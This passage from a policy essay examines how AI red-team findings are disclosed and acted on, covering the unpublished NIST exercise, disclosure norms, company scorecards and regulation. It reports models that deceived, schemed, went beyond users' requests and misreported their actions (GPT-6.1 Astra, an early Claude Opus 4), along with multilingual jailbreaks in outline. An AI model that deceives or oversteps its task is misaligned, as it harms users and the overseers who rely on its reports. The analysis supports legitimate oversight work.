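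Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an "audit card" covering these subjects, along with the evaluators' assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limits of the work. Evaluators could black out confidential parts. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which they can't tell from a report that omits the subject entirely.

### The American report that never appeared

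In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence as part of its ARIA programme. In August 2025, WIRED reported that the participants had found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards and that the government had not published their report.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's account of the study, in which testers targeted Meta's Llama, a platform called Anote, a video-avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers got other systems to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks.

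The organisers later confirmed much of the design in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They chose the red-teamers from the 30 best performers in an online round that 457 people had entered. The red-teamers worked in two teams on products from four companies that had applied to take part. They also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful as a guide to testing. WIRED reported that they found some of the list's categories too vague.

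Kennedy and colleagues refer only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and don't count the findings, so the figure of 139 depends on WIRED's reporting. Many of the 139 findings could be variations on a few ideas. A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report existed and was never published.

The reason is less certain. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In July 2025, the new administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

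The report on the conference exercise still doesn't seem to be public. NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025 (NIST, 2025) and lists an ARIA planning manual from September 2026, but neither is the report on the exercise.

Tiered disclosure would have made it easy to publish most of the report. Representatives of the companies were at the event, so they could have started repairs at once while the exact prompts stayed private. Publishing the criticism of NIST's list would have helped other testers without helping attackers. Even a general warning that safeguards were weaker in Gujarati would have been useful to a hospital with Gujarati-speaking patients.

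Governments can keep the rules for testing secret as well as the results. In October 2026 the White House's cyber office refused to release any of 30 records on the voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records came to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government had reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy Project, the non-profit suing for the documents. Some secrecy may be justified, since the framework concerns models with strong hacking abilities. But the office maintained that it could release no part of any record, and it is hard to see how attackers could use a rule on, say, how long a review lasts.

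Another US government body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has been much more open. In November 2026 it published results showing that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). GAO works for Congress and doesn't answer to the president, whereas NIST belongs to the Commerce Department. Two cases can't prove that GAO's independence explains its openness, but they suggest that the decision to publish should rest with someone who has little to lose from a bad result.

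### What can nearly always be published

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, comes closest to an official view. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes that paper in a series by members of the international network of government institutes and describes it as "a case for maximum transparency". Evaluators should publish by default and withhold only what could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. Trusted bodies can see more than the public, and developers may need full details of the flaws in their own systems.

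To keep tests from being spoiled, the Canadian institute holds back a large share of the questions. Suppose the triage vendor's program gets 99% of the published cases right but only 90% of similar cases that the evaluator kept private. The vendor has probably trained it on the published cases, and the 90% is the better guide to how well it will perform with real patients. For dangerous subjects, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the questions and perhaps publish harmless invented examples.

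The institute also wants almost every score to come with a range. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a score of 87 for another model doesn't show that it is better. Publishing the range takes little effort and doesn't help attackers.

The guidance leaves evaluators to decide what is too sensitive and sets no date for releasing it later. A company could therefore follow it in good faith and still withhold too much. Most of what readers need, though, isn't sensitive at all. The main exception is that the model's name and the overall result may have to wait while a dangerous flaw remains open. Otherwise, a company or evaluator can nearly always publish:

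- the question the test was meant to answer, and the kind of use it applies to
- the version tested, the dates, and which safeguards were switched on
- the testers' number, expertise, hours and budget
- what access they had, and anything they asked for and didn't get
- who chose and paid them, their other ties to the company, and who could edit the report
- what counted as a failure, who or what judged it, and how often a person checked the judge
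- the number of attempts and failures, with a range of uncertainty for any rate
- what result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the testers wrote that down beforehand
- what they didn't test
- how many other exercises the same system went through, including unpublished ones
- whether the developer repaired the problems, and whether anyone tested the repairs
- what kinds of information the report leaves out, why, when they might be released, and which outsider has checked them

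## Whether findings change what companies and governments do

Even a report with everything on that list improves safety only if someone acts on it. If testers tell the triage vendor that its program misses heart attacks that follow heavy meals, the vendor can retrain it, warn hospitals, dispute the finding or do nothing. Frontier developers have the same choices, and researchers have begun to count how often developers visibly act on findings.

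### What followed 179 serious findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard. The test for a hazard was what developers' own safety frameworks treat as hazardous, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as trivial.

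Of the 211 findings, 179 met the criteria the researchers had set beforehand for a significant risk. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

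The main limit of this method is that it counts an unannounced repair as no response. Suppose an institute tells a developer about a prompt that gets its model to give advice on nerve agents. If the developer blocks the prompt the next day but never mentions it, the finding is counted as if the developer had ignored it. The same happens if the company announces a stronger filter without mentioning the institute. Companies can have decent reasons for keeping quiet, since describing a repair may help someone get around it.

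How to interpret the 86% depends heavily on how many problems companies fixed without announcing it. If they quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, 43% of all significant findings would remain unaddressed. If they quietly fixed nine in ten, about 9% would. The public record can't show which is closer to the truth. A company that has made many unannounced fixes could demonstrate this by publishing a list of them once the details are no longer dangerous.

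A company's public response to a finding doesn't prove that the fix worked. After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI's own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute could not properly test that version, so it could not confirm that the jailbreak it had found no longer worked.

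The count also covers only what outsiders published. Developers often repair faults that their own staff or contractors find before release, as OpenAI did with DALL-E's filters, but the count excludes those repairs. It also excludes findings that companies kept private. GovAI warns that some agreements with embedded evaluators contain an exit clause that lets the developer limit public disclosure to a statement that a review took place.

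Casper also helped to write Brundage and colleagues' auditing plan, so it is no surprise that he and his co-authors recommend formal duties to respond. That preference doesn't affect their central result, which is that for most serious findings by outsiders, a reader can't tell whether the company did anything in response.

### Scoring the promises

Other researchers have instead started with what companies promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gives nine companies school-style grades.

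| What the researchers scored | Companies | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | 13% (Apple) | 83% (OpenAI) | Mean 53% |
| The red-teaming commitment alone | 16 | 0% (six companies) | 100% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Mean 35% |
| The content of company safety frameworks | 12 | 8% (Cohere) | 34% (Anthropic) | Median 18% |
| How well companies assess the risks of their main models | 9 | F (four companies) | C+ (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) | Median D− |

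Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had made public by the end of 2024. Three of the questions concerned red-teaming. Seven companies had shown that they did red-teaming internally, and eight had shown that they used outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their tests covered all the risks named in the commitments, from biological weapons to discrimination.

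As in the Belfer study, a company scored zero where it had disclosed nothing. The companies had promised public reports in only one of the eight commitments, so a company with a zero for red-teaming may have tested its models without disclosing it. Missing disclosure counts more against a company on the one commitment that was about publishing. Amazon, Google and Meta earned most of the points for public reporting, but none of them got the point for reporting the adversarial tests that informed a release decision. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether red-teaming influenced the decision.

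A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but the Forum's members include the largest developers, which might have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report which actions they would not have taken without a commitment.

The safety frameworks matter more here because they are supposed to connect test results to decisions. Stelling and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, say a company should name a measurable warning sign, state the level of protection it will require if the sign appears, and commit to pausing if it can't provide that protection. For example, a company might promise that if testers get usable weapons advice from a model within ten hours, it will hold the model back until a new team has tried for a hundred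 hours and failed. An outsider could check whether the company had kept such a promise.

Most frameworks are much vaguer. They use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company broke its commitment. They also often don't specify who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks, which open-ended red-teaming could help find. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 51%.

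These scores are harsh, partly because Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from long-established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers also scored documents, and a company may act more firmly than its documents require. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders can't predict what a company will do than that the company will do nothing.

The Future of Life Institute's index, which looks at actual testing, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a varied group of outside testers. The previous edition, from late 2025, listed nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, including the British and American government institutes. It found no mention of outside testing for the main models of Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI reported commissioning outside tests but didn't name the testers.

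OpenAI's programme was broad, but its outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had already put the model into wide internal use. The tests could therefore inform the public release but not the earlier decision to use the model internally.

The 2026 index is more critical of what happens after a test. It found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It recommended removing OpenAI leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their limits, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did.

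The institute campaigns on AI risk, and part of its index gives companies credit for supporting positions the institute favours, such as a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The risk-assessment grade doesn't include those indicators, but it does include the panel's judgement.

### Tests that changed a release

Some tests have clearly affected what a company did. None of the six exercises that Feffer and Sinha compared had led a developer to withhold a model, but testing has since led at least one developer to do so.

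On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

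This is strong evidence that a voluntary test can stop a commercially valuable product. OpenAI had advertised the model as leading in software engineering, science and other fields, so the company probably lost something by holding it back. Doing worse than a predecessor is a clear reason to stop, but because the standard is relative, a model could meet it by being slightly more honest than the last one and still be too deceptive to release.

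The case also suggests why outsiders may undercount such decisions. OpenAI confirmed the news only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Without that report, the public might have known only that an expected model was late. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In August, OpenAI tested Astra, an earlier model in the same series, and concluded that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* explains that a model reaches that level under OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets when given only a general goal. The company paused some internal work on the model and strengthened its security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights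 AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this perhaps the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, and notes that OpenAI always meant to release Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model came out, reports that the company isolated the model more strictly during development and began encrypting saved copies of it and monitoring everything it did, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. This evaluation could matter beyond GPT-6 Astra, because a model that fails is automatically withheld from staff at an early stage.

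The pause in training after the Hugging Face intrusion also contributed to the slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it lasted two weeks for some training and longer for certain larger runs. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI would have done based on test results alone.

Outside testers have had less decisive effects. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to a fault in that version, which it said it had since fixed, and released a later version instead. The public can't tell whether the company would have released the early version without Apollo's warning.

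| Model | Who found the problem | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, early version (2025) | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version that it said had fixed the fault |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI | OpenAI changed the safeguards and released it, but the institute couldn't verify the final version |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI paused some work, added safeguards and released it |
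| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI did not release it |

In all four cases the developer made the decision, and the only model withheld altogether was one that the developer's own researchers had criticised. Four well-known cases can't establish how often tests change a release. They do show that an internal team can sometimes override a launch date, and that an outside evaluator's influence still depends on how the company chooses to respond.

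### What governments have done

Casper and colleagues also documented some policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Like the count for companies, this one may miss some cases, because an official may act on a finding without citing it or pass it to a developer in private.

Governments can act quickly to restrict a model if they choose to. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Penn described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Within days, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the model's suspension, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied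 to OpenAI's Sol model.

The US government could already use export controls to interrupt the release of a frontier model, even if Congress passes none of the bills before it. But export controls are a poor tool for acting on most red-team findings, because they exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. An official could hardly use them against a triage assistant that misses heart attacks. A company also learns little about how to pass a test from an order based on general national security concerns.

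*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner at the AI extinction-risk group ControlAI, argues that evaluations have shifted the burden of proof from companies to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous when the developer should have to show that it is safe. The Belfer results partly support this complaint, since even a demonstrated danger usually led to no visible response. But abandoning evaluations wouldn't shift the burden back to companies, and it would have removed the tests that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public.

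### Duties to respond in aviation and medicine

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules on response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. Aviation and medicines provide examples of such rules.

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of confirming them. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to return in November 2020, but required airlines to install new flight-control software, test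 the sensors and make a readiness flight with each aircraft before putting it back into service.

These powers didn't prevent the second crash. After the first, in October 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second killed 157 people the following March. A duty to respond helps only if the authority enforcing it recognises how serious the problem is.

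Aviation also has a lighter duty, to respond to safety recommendations, which might suit AI better at this stage. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must give reasons for a refusal, and the public can read the exchange.

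Drug companies must respond to regulators' findings both before and after a medicine goes on sale. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds an application inadequate, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can't sell the drug until it has resolved them. After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. If the FDA decides that new evidence calls for a warning on the label, the company has 30 days to propose one or explain why it disagrees, and the FDA can then order the change.

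| | US aircraft | US medicines | EU rules for the most capable models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | Certain defects, within 24 hours | Serious unexpected side effects, within 15 days | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| Who can order a repair | The FAA | The FDA, which can order new warnings | The European Commission | The act gives nobody this power |
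| Who judges whether the repair is enough | The FAA | The FDA | The developer first, though the AI Office can run its own tests | The developer |
| Who can stop use | The FAA | The FDA, by withdrawing approval | The European Commission | The act gives nobody this power |

The Code of Practice that supports the EU's rules comes close to requiring companies to fix problems and retest. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and assess the risks again. But the company makes that judgement itself, and the Commission can step in only if it notices that something is wrong.

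Neither California's act nor the EU's has an equivalent of the 90-day reply to an outside finding. If a university publishes a new jailbreak, neither law obliges the developer to answer. A rule could require developers to reply in public within 90 days, stating whether they accept the finding, what they changed and who retested it. They could withhold dangerous details. Similarly, for embedded assessments, GovAI sees value in publishing the evaluators' recommendations together with the developer's response.

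The Belfer figures suggest that such a rule would not bury companies in weak complaints, though companies might object that it would. If the rule applied only to findings that met the significant-risk criteria, the whole industry would have received 179 over three and a half years, or about four a month. The number would grow as testing became cheaper, and someone would have to decide which findings qualified.

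*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the body overseeing evaluators receive every full report, including the confidential parts, so that it can hold the company to any corrective action. A business that uses the model would see the findings relevant to its own product, but not the developer's trade secrets. For example, the hospital would learn that the assistant misreads heavy meals, and an official would know that the vendor had promised to fix it.

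A duty to repair is harder to apply to AI than a duty to reply, because fixes for jailbreaks are often partial. A rule requiring fixes would have to specify how rare or how difficult a successful attack must become.

### Whether the new AI laws do better

It is too early to know whether legal duties make AI companies respond to findings more often than pledges do. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach. The Commission could not enforce the EU's duty to test until August 2026, the last month the Belfer study covers. California's first annual summary of reported incidents isn't due until 2027.

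Some early signs suggest that the laws affect what companies write. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The weakening of pause pledges may be an unwelcome effect of California's fines for breaking a framework, which give companies a reason to promise less. Competition could also explain the change. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

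The index ranked Mistral, Europe's leading developer, last of the nine companies for safety. This looks bad for European regulation, but one company's grade is weak evidence against it, particularly because the panel's evidence ended in June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines.

A fair comparison would be difficult even with more time. Large developers sell much the same models in Europe and America, so a repair that EU law prompted would also protect American users, and the two groups would look alike. Researchers could instead compare findings from before and after August 2026, but they would have to separate the effect of the law from everything else that changed that summer, including the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's stricter internal rules. A duty to publish responses would also complicate the comparison by increasing the number of documented responses even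 if companies repaired no more faults.

Better evidence that duties can change conduct comes from outside AI. In the Gujarat trial, factories cut their pollution once auditors reported it more truthfully to a regulator that could punish the factories. *Unmitigated?* (2026) draws a similar lesson from climate reporting, which became useful after companies had a common framework and then mandates that changed their behaviour. Emissions are easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive, so neither example shows how large the effect would be for AI.

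There is no baseline for how often the makers of high-risk applications, such as medical, hiring or lending tools, respond when someone finds a fault. The Belfer study covers only frontier models. *Unmitigated?* gives a rough indication of how much companies outside the AI industry still have to do. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 32% had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%. Companies that did acknowledge risks mostly mentioned operational ones such as discrimination. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, but a patient or job applicant would have no way of knowing.
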